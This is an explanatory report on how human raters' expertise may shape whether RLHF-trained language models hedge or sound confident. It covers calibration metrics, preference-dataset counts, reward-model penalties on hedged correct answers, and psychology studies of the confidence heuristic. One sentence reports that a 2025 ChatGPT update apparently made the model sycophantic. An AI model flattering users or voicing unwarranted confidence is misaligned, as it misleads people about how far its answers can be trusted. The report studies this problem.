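# How evaluator expertise shapes a language model's expressed uncertainty and hedging

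## What does it mean for a language model to hedge, and who rates its answers?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. Companies that build chatbots train their models partly on people's judgements of sample answers, so their preferences can affect both what a chatbot says and how sure it sounds. One hypothesis is that people without specialist knowledge reward confident, fluent answers, while experts reward expressions of doubt where an answer really might be wrong, and that the balance between the two groups determines how confident the trained model sounds.

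### One answer, three wordings

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Mauritania, which can reply "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". All three replies name the correct city and differ only in how sure they sound. Linguists call the words that make this difference epistemic markers. A marker that lowers expressed confidence, such as "maybe", is a hedge, and one that raises it, such as "I'm 100% certain", is a booster; some papers use "weakener" and "strengthener" instead. An answer with no marker is a plain statement. Readers tend to take plain statements as confident, so leaving out a hedge also affects how sure an answer sounds. Verbal confidence is how sure an answer sounds from its wording, regardless of what happened inside the model.

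Researchers usually find markers with word lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear" among the hedges, and "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly" among the boosters. Its matching rule skips a marker if any of the three words before it is a negation, because "not clearly" does not express confidence. Zhou and colleagues built their lists of 105 hedges and 76 boosters from text that models wrote. Some phrases fell between hedges and boosters, and participants in their experiments varied considerably in whether they relied on answers containing them.

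Counting hedges measures doubt only roughly, because people also hedge to be polite. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is a softened accusation, and speakers soften more when they address a boss or a teacher. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found something similar when they put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different social settings. The models almost always expressed some uncertainty when playing a citizen answering a monarch, but expressed much less when answering the same questions in a neutral setting.

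Hedges can be rare in ordinary use, even where they would help. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses.

### Internal probability, stated numbers and wording

The word "confidence" covers at least three different things in this literature. The first is a model's internal probability. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, so a researcher can look up the probability it gave to option B on a multiple-choice question. If the developer keeps these probabilities private, the researcher can ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. The second is a number that the model writes out on request, such as "I'm 70% sure". The third is verbal confidence, the subject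 here, which the model conveys through ordinary wording.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that a model's internal probabilities usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it expresses when asked. So a model can have usable information about how likely it is to be right that its answer leaves out.

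A model's "perhaps" might have a consistent meaning, though not the one a person would intend. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's internal confidence in each sentence by sampling further answers and taking the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged these figures for each marker and checked how well the average predicted internal confidence in new sentences with the same marker. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the new questions came from the same set, and by 0.26 when they came from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to do better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its markers barely differed in the confidence behind them.

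Most of the models kept their markers in a fairly stable order from task to task, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences with no marker, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges at all seems to be more informative than which hedge it uses.

### Calibration, and why hedging everything falls short of it

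Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often the answers given with that confidence are right. Suppose a model calls 100 answers "almost certain", readers take that phrase to mean 90%, and 70 of the answers are right. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this sum to a model that uses many levels of confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

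$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}$ is the share of the bin that is right and $\text{conf}$ is its average confidence. If the same model hedges another 100 answers with "maybe", readers take that to mean 40% confidence, and 50 of the answers are right, that bin has a gap of 10 points. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is half of the first bin's 20 points plus half of the second's 10, or 15 points, where zero is a perfect score.

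Hedges are hard to convert into numbers because people interpret them differently. In experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, acknowledge that one reader could reasonably put "I believe the answer is apple" at 30% and another at 70%. They still used average ratings from crowdworkers, and trained a small model to convert any hedged sentence into a score. Averaging is probably the best anyone can do, but the same answer can still be well calibrated for one reader and overconfident for another.

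Tao and colleagues used that converter to compare wording and stated numbers on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 54 points in its default wording and 49 when it gave a number. Instructing it to hedge when uncertain lowered the ECE of its wording to 20. The same instruction barely changed GPT-5's ECE, which was 47 points before and after. Both models date from 2025, and the levels will have changed since. This study and Liu and Cohan's measure the behaviour that the hypothesis about expertise is meant to explain, but neither tests any part of the hypothesis, because neither varied who had rated the models in training.

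Hedging every answer is a poor fix for overconfidence. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and starts every answer with "maybe". If readers take "maybe" to mean 40%, the model is underconfident by 30 points, which is worse than the 20 points by which it was overconfident when it called every answer almost certain. If it instead used a phrase that readers take to mean 70%, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but readers still wouldn't know which 30 answers to distrust.

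This second model lacks what Steyvers and Peters call sensitivity, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In tests by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5's default wording scored 0.504 on SimpleQA.

To be worth rewarding, "calibrated hedging" has to mean hedging on the answers most likely to be wrong, about as strongly as the odds warrant. A rater who simply likes modest language would also reward a model that hedges on everything. To reward only well-placed hedges, a rater needs some idea of whether the answer is right, so the rater's expertise matters.

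### How a rating reaches the model

The main route from people's judgements to a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people are predicted to prefer. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and usually from example answers too. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the stages that follow, which in outline are these:

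1. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Human raters compare the answers and choose or rank them. If several people rate the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer and gives any new answer a score.
4. The developers train the language model against the reward model, so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

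Raters can influence how a reward model scores hedging even if nobody asks them about confidence. If a rater sees "It's Nouakchott" next to "maybe it's Nouakchott" and picks the first, the data include the choice but not the reason, so the reward model can learn from the missing hedge as readily as from any other difference between the answers.

One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so raters' tastes still matter. In another, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does the ranking, often by principles the developers wrote, so human raters have at most an indirect influence.

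The usual statistical model behind RLHF treats all raters as alike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, notes that raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Unless developers adjust for these differences, a cardiologist's choice between two answers about heart failure counts as much as anyone else's, so the rater mix, meaning the shares of lay and expert judgements in the training data, matters a great deal.

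### Who does the rating

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI for InstructGPT, an early model it trained with RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors took a screening test, went through onboarding, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time. The contractors had training in the task, but OpenAI had not picked them as specialists in medicine or law.

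In a 2022 project that Coyne describes, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of the workers' dialogues. OpenAI, by contrast, had used agreement with its own researchers as a selection criterion, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

Recruiting specialists to rate answers has since become a business. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes how the San Francisco company Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers and places them part-time with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The contractors grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. When raters follow a rubric instead of choosing freely between two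 answers, whether a well-placed hedge earns credit depends on whether the rubric's writer thought to include a criterion for it.

Ordinary users rate answers too. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The company initially assessed that this change, combined with others, may have made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please.

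A lay rater judges answers without specialist knowledge of their subject, while an expert rater judges answers in a field where they have training or professional experience. The same person can be either, depending on the question, so Mercor's doctors are expert raters on drug interactions but lay raters on tax law.

### What "expertise" covers

Subject knowledge is the obvious part of a rater's expertise. It lets the rater spot errors and notice when a confident claim has little evidence behind it.

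Time and tools for checking can replace some of that knowledge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", the preference for a fluent wrong answer, among the common faults of preference data, and its suggested remedies include expert labels and fact-checking. A layperson with a search engine and half an hour may well catch a mistake that a hurried professional misses. Many raters are hurried. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the working conditions of data workers in the United States.

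Training in the rating task is separate from subject expertise. A chemistry professor may never have considered whether a hedge should count for or against an answer, while a contractor who knows no chemistry may have pages of guidance on it. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their own bias against uncertain language, which would require no subject knowledge.

The last component is reflective thinking, the habit of stopping to examine a first impression. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often make up a preference on the spot from whatever cues are at hand. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An assured tone may be one of the cues raters use, but these ratings concerned harm rather than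 confidence, and inconsistency is only a rough sign of hasty judgement.

An experiment that compares doctors with crowdworkers may vary all of these at once, while one that gives crowdworkers a search engine varies only their means of checking answers. Both might count as studies of "expertise", but their results could differ.

Coyne argues that whether experts should have the larger say depends on what the ratings are for. If the ratings are evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, the rater's knowledge matters. If they are evidence about what the public wants, a representative sample is better and special qualifications are irrelevant. Hedging raises both a question of fact, whether "probably" fits the odds, and a question of taste, whether people enjoy reading it.

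### The hypothesis as three links

With these terms in place, the hypothesis comes to three claims:

1. Lay raters favour confidence. Between two answers with the same content, they tend to choose the one that sounds surer.
2. Expert raters favour calibrated hedging. They prefer a hedge where the answer may well be wrong and a firm statement where it is solid.
3. The rater mix carries through to the model. More lay judgements in the training data make the model sound surer, and more expert judgements bring its wording closer to its real chance of error.

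Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Testing the claim about lay raters means holding an answer's content fixed and changing only the markers. Testing the claim about experts also requires answers that differ in how likely they are to be right, because otherwise a preference for calibrated hedging looks the same as a preference for hedging in general. Testing the claim about the mix means training models on ratings from different mixes of raters and comparing how the models word their answers. This last claim could be false even if both claims about raters are true, for example if the reward model learns the lay raters' simple preference for a sure tone but not the experts' more conditional one.

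## Do human raters mark down hedged answers?

If lay raters favour confident answers, the preference should show up in the comparisons that developers train on. Zhou and colleagues examined four public datasets in which each comparison pairs a text the rater chose with one the rater rejected. Raters showed a mild dislike of hedges but no preference for boosters (expressions of certainty), although the researchers had expected to find more boosters in the chosen texts.

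### Markers in four preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues searched four collections for the markers on their lists and compared the preferred texts with the rejected ones. The collections were OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, OpenAI's feedback on summaries, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise.

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
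| Contain a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |

In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, which have no marker, and 8% less often than boosted ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. Both gaps between plain and marked texts are statistically significant. This preference for plain texts fits the hypothesis only if plain statements count as confident. They probably do, since participants in a separate game that Zhou and colleagues ran relied on plain and boosted answers about equally.

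These effects are small. Every pair contributes one chosen and one rejected text, so the percentages in the table imply that raters chose about 47 of every 100 texts containing a hedge and 48 of every 100 containing a booster. Raters who ignored these markers would have chosen 50. More than nine texts in ten contained no marker from either list, so the result comes from a small part of the data.

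The lists are another source of error. They come from answers to multiple-choice questions, and Zhou and colleagues warn that they may need adapting for other kinds of text. When a model summarises someone's post, for example, a "maybe" might express that person's uncertainty rather than the model's.

The analysis is also a rather indirect test of whether lay raters favour confidence, because it pools all the raters, whatever they knew about the subject. The word "Synthetic" in the name of one collection suggests that software produced at least part of it, so some of the raters may not have been people.

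### Hedges often come with worse answers

A rater might reject a hedged answer because of the hedge or because the answer is bad, and counting markers can't separate the two. The distinction could matter a lot, because in Zhou and colleagues' own 2023 tests of nine chatbots on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and boosted ones 53%.

Imagine raters who care only about correctness. If exactly one answer in a pair is right, they choose it, and otherwise they toss a coin. Suppose each pair sets a hedged answer against a boosted one, with those accuracy rates and no connection between the two. The hedged answer then wins with probability

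$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.32 - 0.53}{2} = 0.395$$

These raters are indifferent to hedging, yet they choose the hedged answer only about 40% of the time, a bigger gap than in the real data. It wouldn't be fair to treat 40% as a prediction, because real raters often can't tell which answer is right and the preference datasets contain different questions.

 The calculation does show that a difference in quality could be large enough to produce the whole effect.

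Models hedge more when they are wrong, which makes simple comparisons between lay and expert raters misleading. An expert who reliably spots the right answer would reject hedged answers more often than a layperson who guesses, even if hedging itself affected neither rater's judgment.

Sometimes the hedged answer is also the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints an example from PRISM, a dataset of ratings from a demographically diverse group. A user asked who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and the user should check a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was hedged but also correct and much fuller.

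Hedged answers probably get higher ratings for their length, because caveats add words and raters tend to like longer answers. But hedged answers are also often lower in quality, which reduces their ratings. Without controls for both length and quality, it is hard to tell whether Zhou and colleagues' figures overstate or understate raters' dislike of hedging.

### What reward models learned

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these four collections. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Across 183 of these pairs, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges -1.86.

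Only differences between reward scores have a meaning. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model for comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The gap between plain openings and hedges is 5.89, which corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain one wins. In the datasets, plain texts beat hedged ones only about 52% to 55% of the time, depending on whether "9% less often" means a relative difference or percentage points. The raters' preferences can hardly explain a gap as large as 5.89.

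The test itself is the most likely cause. "I think it's" is an unfinished sentence with no answer, unlike the complete texts in the training data, so a reward model's scores for such inputs may mean very little.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a better version of the test in *One Bias After Another*. They gave five reward models, including OpenAssistant's, complete answers worded both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model competent at the task should rank plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers.

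The models mostly failed to do this. Hedging the right answer made OpenAssistant's model 9.4 percentage points less likely to prefer it to a wrong one. For the four newer models, the drop was 22.6 to 30.6 points. On school mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time, preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged right one nearly three times in four. Given two wordings of the same wrong answer, it picked the hedged one 0.7% of the time.

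The exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged wording of wrong answers higher 63% of the time on one set of questions. OpenAssistant's model scored the plain wording of wrong answers higher between 61% and 73% of the time, a much weaker tendency than the earlier probe implied.

Because the answer stays the same in both wordings, its quality can't explain these penalties. But the experiment tested reward models, not people. It helps explain how a dislike of hedging might pass from ratings into training, though it doesn't show whether the penalty began with human raters, the way developers curated the data, or the underlying language model. Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty to within four points of zero by removing a single direction from each model's internal activations. That suggests the models were reacting to the hedge largely as a surface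 feature.

### Hedging in public votes

More recent human ratings give mixed results. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed PRISM and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and MultiPref. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. The researchers used 10,000 of its English conversations from the summer of 2024. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each rated by two experts and two non-experts. The figures below combine the expert and non-expert ratings.

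The researchers asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer in each pair made "more confident statements" and which acknowledged its own limitations or uncertainty more. They then checked how often people had preferred that answer. Their main measure, called strength, combines two things:

$$\text{strength} = (2 \times \text{agreement} - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the two answers differed on a trait. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the human choice matched the trait. In the Arena data, acknowledged uncertainty had a strength of -0.05, which looks negligible, but the trait was relevant in only 27% of pairs. The results are easier to read when converted back into win rates.

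| Dataset | More confident answer won | Answer acknowledging more uncertainty won |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 61.5% | 41% |
| MultiPref | 64.5% | 53% |
| PRISM | 61% | 48% |

Raters disliked uncertainty in Arena, showed almost no such dislike in PRISM and slightly preferred uncertainty in MultiPref. They preferred confident answers in all three. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding on boosters, because a plain, direct answer can sound more confident than the alternative without containing any boosters.

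Neither column isolates the effect of tone, because people in all three datasets also preferred longer answers and answers that the language model judged more factually correct. Arena voters also disliked refusals and evasive answers, and a chatbot that declines to answer often mentions its limitations. Some of the apparent penalty for uncertainty may therefore be a penalty for unhelpfulness.

The labels are also unreliable. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They did not check the uncertainty label this way. In a separate comparison of models, replacing Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the labeller changed GPT-5.1's strength for confident statements from -0.12 to 0.44, so the two labellers evidently applied the label "confident" quite differently.

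Another analysis offers weak evidence in the opposite direction. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that human voters slightly disfavoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes "rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty", while three language models acting as judges favoured them. But "embracing uncertainty" may refer to advice about how to live rather than to hedging in the answer itself.

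Chatbot Arena's operators have published adjustments for formatting and sentiment, but neither controls for hedging. None of these analyses of human votes holds both correctness and length fixed, so the pattern Zhou and colleagues found remains plausible but unconfirmed. Experiments that directly vary an answer's assertiveness, as *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) did, come closer to isolating the effect of tone.

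### Claims that go further than the data

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) states as fact that human raters "penalize responses that admit uncertainty" and that training therefore rewards confident fluency. It is a philosophical essay and presents no rating data of its own. The mild average dislike of hedges found in datasets that mix good and bad answers supports a much weaker claim.

Ulmer and colleagues are more careful, but they take the low reward scores for hedges as a sign of bias in the human preference data. The direct count from the same datasets is better evidence about people, and it shows a far smaller effect. Zhou and colleagues put the reward-model result under a heading about bias "towards certainty", although boosters scored well below plain statements. In the text, they say more precisely that annotators are biased against hedges but not in favour of certainty.

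Zhou and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges, while their earlier versions used more hedges than boosters. Raters in these datasets did not reward boosters, though that shift might suggest they did.

### When raters disagree with themselves

A small average bias could also be hard to interpret because individual raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated near-identical material more than once. In PRISM, 19.9% of such pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harmful prompts, the figure was 35.7%. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

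They then classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They attributed 57% to "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion but gave a score anyway, and 32% to preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to ratings in general. The researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention isn't the only cause.

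Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. They suggest that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration came to the rater's mind. A hedged answer can be read in the same two ways, though they did not test hedging.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found similar inconsistency in one of the collections that Zhou and colleagues used. They had 33 graduate students re-rate 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. Two raters made the same choice 59% of the time, with "no preference" as a third option. Each student also scored the answers one at a time, and those scores agreed with the student's direct comparison in 60% of cases. Outright reversals were rarer, since the figures rise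 to 81% and 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice.

Random inconsistency of this kind would hide part of a real dislike of hedges, though perhaps not much of it. Suppose 40% of choices are random and raters choose the hedged text 47% of the time overall. In the remaining choices, they must then pick it about 45% of the time, which is still only a mild preference against it. Random choices also can't create a bias against hedges, because they don't depend on the wording. But if raters with no settled view make up a judgement on the spot and use tone as a cue, their choices will lean the same way and won't cancel out, though a change in the instructions might remove the lean.

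The average also doesn't show how the dislike is spread across raters. If 6 raters in 100 always rejected the hedged text and the other 94 ignored hedges, the overall figure would be the same 47%. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gives some reason to take such differences seriously, because it found that PRISM's raters differed consistently in how much weight they gave particular features of an answer. However, its estimates for any one person were poorly reproducible because each had rated so few conversations. The mix of raters could therefore matter even where the average bias is close to zero, but identifying the people who reject hedges would take many more ratings from each rater.

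## Why might someone who cannot check an answer prefer the confident one?

A rater who doesn't know the capital of Mauritania still has to choose between "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", with little but the wording to go on. Psychologists call the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy the "confidence heuristic". Their experiments mostly involve human advisers and witnesses rather than chatbots, so they support only by analogy the claim that lay raters favour confidence. Their advantage over preference data is that the experimenter can fix how often a speaker is right and vary only how sure the speaker sounds.

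### Two advisers with the same record

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser agreed with the moderate one about which stocks would rise but was more confident. If the moderate adviser put the chance of a rise at 65%, the extreme one put it at 80%. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that both advisers picked the right direction for 18 of the 24 stocks.

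In all three of Price and Stone's experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds said they would hire that adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions, although the two advisers' records were identical.

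There is another explanation, which Price and Stone acknowledge. Suppose a stock really does have a 65% chance of rising. If it rises, 80% was the closer forecast, and if it falls, 65% was. So the extreme adviser looks better 65% of the time. A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. On average, the two advisers' penalties are:

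$$\text{moderate: } 0.65(1-0.65)^2 + 0.35(0-0.65)^2 \approx 0.23$$

$$\text{extreme: } 0.65(1-0.80)^2 + 0.35(0-0.80)^2 = 0.25$$

The extreme adviser's misses are larger, so the moderate adviser has the lower penalty and is the better forecaster. A student who counted how often each adviser came closer would still pick the extreme one, without taking confidence into account.

Sah and colleagues add that the students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they had little reason to track accuracy carefully. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking leaned further towards the extreme adviser, so being more thoughtful doesn't seem to have protected them. However, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert.

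### When a confident tone is good evidence

Preferring the confident speaker can be sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace the idea to an earlier mathematical model by Thomas and McFadyen. In that model, trusting confidence works well when speakers sound about as sure as their knowledge warrants and want the same outcome as the listener. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and only one has heard reports of the food, that friend will probably sound surer, and the other does well to defer. A customer has less reason to trust a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years, because the dealer gains from the sale whether or not it does.

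Pulford and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic on pairs of people who earned money by agreeing on the right answer. In one experiment, both partners looked at nine photographs of suspects. One had a composite picture that closely resembled the target, the other had a poor likeness, and neither could see the other's picture. The results supported the heuristic. Better evidence made people more confident, and their confidence helped persuade their partners. In a later experiment with geometric shapes, the effect was similar whether pairs talked face to face or used instant messages. Wording alone therefore seems able to convey confidence, which matters for chatbots that communicate in text.

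Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a listener can learn from tone. Suppose a speaker's answers are right 60% of the time, and the speaker sounds confident on 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Then:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confident}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.48}{0.68} \approx 0.71$$

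$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{hedged}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.12}{0.32} \approx 0.38$$

A rater who can't check either answer does well to choose the confident one here. When one answer is confident, the other is hedged, and only one is right, the confident one is right 80% of the time, assuming the two answers are otherwise unrelated.

In this example, the hedge is also more informative than the confident tone, because the speaker sounds confident most of the time and the listener already expects it. A confident tone raises the chance that the answer is right by 11 points, from 60% to 71%, while a hedge lowers it by about 22 points. Something similar may help explain why raters in Zhou and colleagues' preference data mildly disliked hedges without favouring boosters.

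Now suppose the speaker sounds confident on 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. If 60% of all answers are right, confident and hedged answers each have a 60% chance of being right. A rater who keeps choosing the confident answer is rewarding style, because tone doesn't help predict which answers are right.

Real models differ in how close they come to this second case. In the SimpleQA tests by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5's default wording separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, so a rater would have learned almost nothing from it. The chatbots that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 were right more often when they used confident wording than when they hedged, so a rater could have learned something from their tone.

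Tone can also become less informative once speakers learn that confidence is rewarded. In the experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers tried to sell their advice to customers. Overconfidence helped them make sales, and competition with other advisers made them more overconfident. Having raters choose between a model's answers may create a similar incentive.

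The same arithmetic suggests why expertise might reduce the influence of tone. Suppose a specialist recognises an answer as a common mistake and gives it only a 5% chance of being right. If the specialist treats tone as informative in the way the first example describes, a confident delivery raises that figure only to about 8%. The same delivery raised the estimate of the rater who started at 60% by 11 points. The two raters can follow the same rule and still respond very differently because the specialist already has better evidence.

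### What people do when they can check

The calibration hypothesis, a rival to the confidence heuristic, holds that people give credit for confidence only when a speaker's accuracy warrants it. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that listeners presume confidence is a valid cue until they see evidence against it. Both accounts predict that people will believe a confident stranger, but they differ on what happens after the stranger makes a mistake.

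Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, used courtroom testimony to test how a witness's confidence affects credibility. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain, and in half of the versions had also got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was.

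In a second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about an unrelated matter, what they had been doing earlier that day. They then favoured the unconfident witness. A rater who spots one confident error in a long answer might likewise trust the rest of it less, even the parts the rater can't check.

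Sah and colleagues then tested how much the ease of checking matters. They recruited 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants spread their confidence across 14 ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 pounds. They then saw an adviser's judgment, such as "65% confident" that the weight lay in a particular band, and could revise their estimate. They knew the adviser had seen a full-body picture, and they could win more lottery tickets by being accurate.

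The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four fictional advisers. Confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For each of the first five photographs, accurate advisers named the correct weight band, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each one. For the last five photographs, they got correct advice without a stated confidence level and received no feedback.

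At the end, participants rated their adviser's competence, reliability and similar qualities, which the researchers averaged into a credibility score on a five-point scale:

| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Inaccurate | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped accurate advisers and hurt inaccurate ones, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. The study also measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

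$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from an adviser and settles on 164 has moved 14 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives a score of 0.7. Accurate advisers scored higher than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), and the adviser's confidence had no significant effect.

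A second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied the feedback. One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, one group never did, and the third could buy that information for one lottery ticket per photograph, when the most they could earn on a photograph was two. Confidence now had a clear effect on persuasion in the two groups that lacked free feedback:

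| Feedback on accuracy | Persuasiveness, confident adviser | Persuasiveness, unconfident adviser | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Costs one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

When feedback was free, participants again rated confident but inaccurate advisers the least credible, at 2.39, compared with 2.98 for equally inaccurate advisers who were unconfident. When there was no feedback, they rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones, by 3.54 to 3.20, and the accuracy of the advice made no difference.

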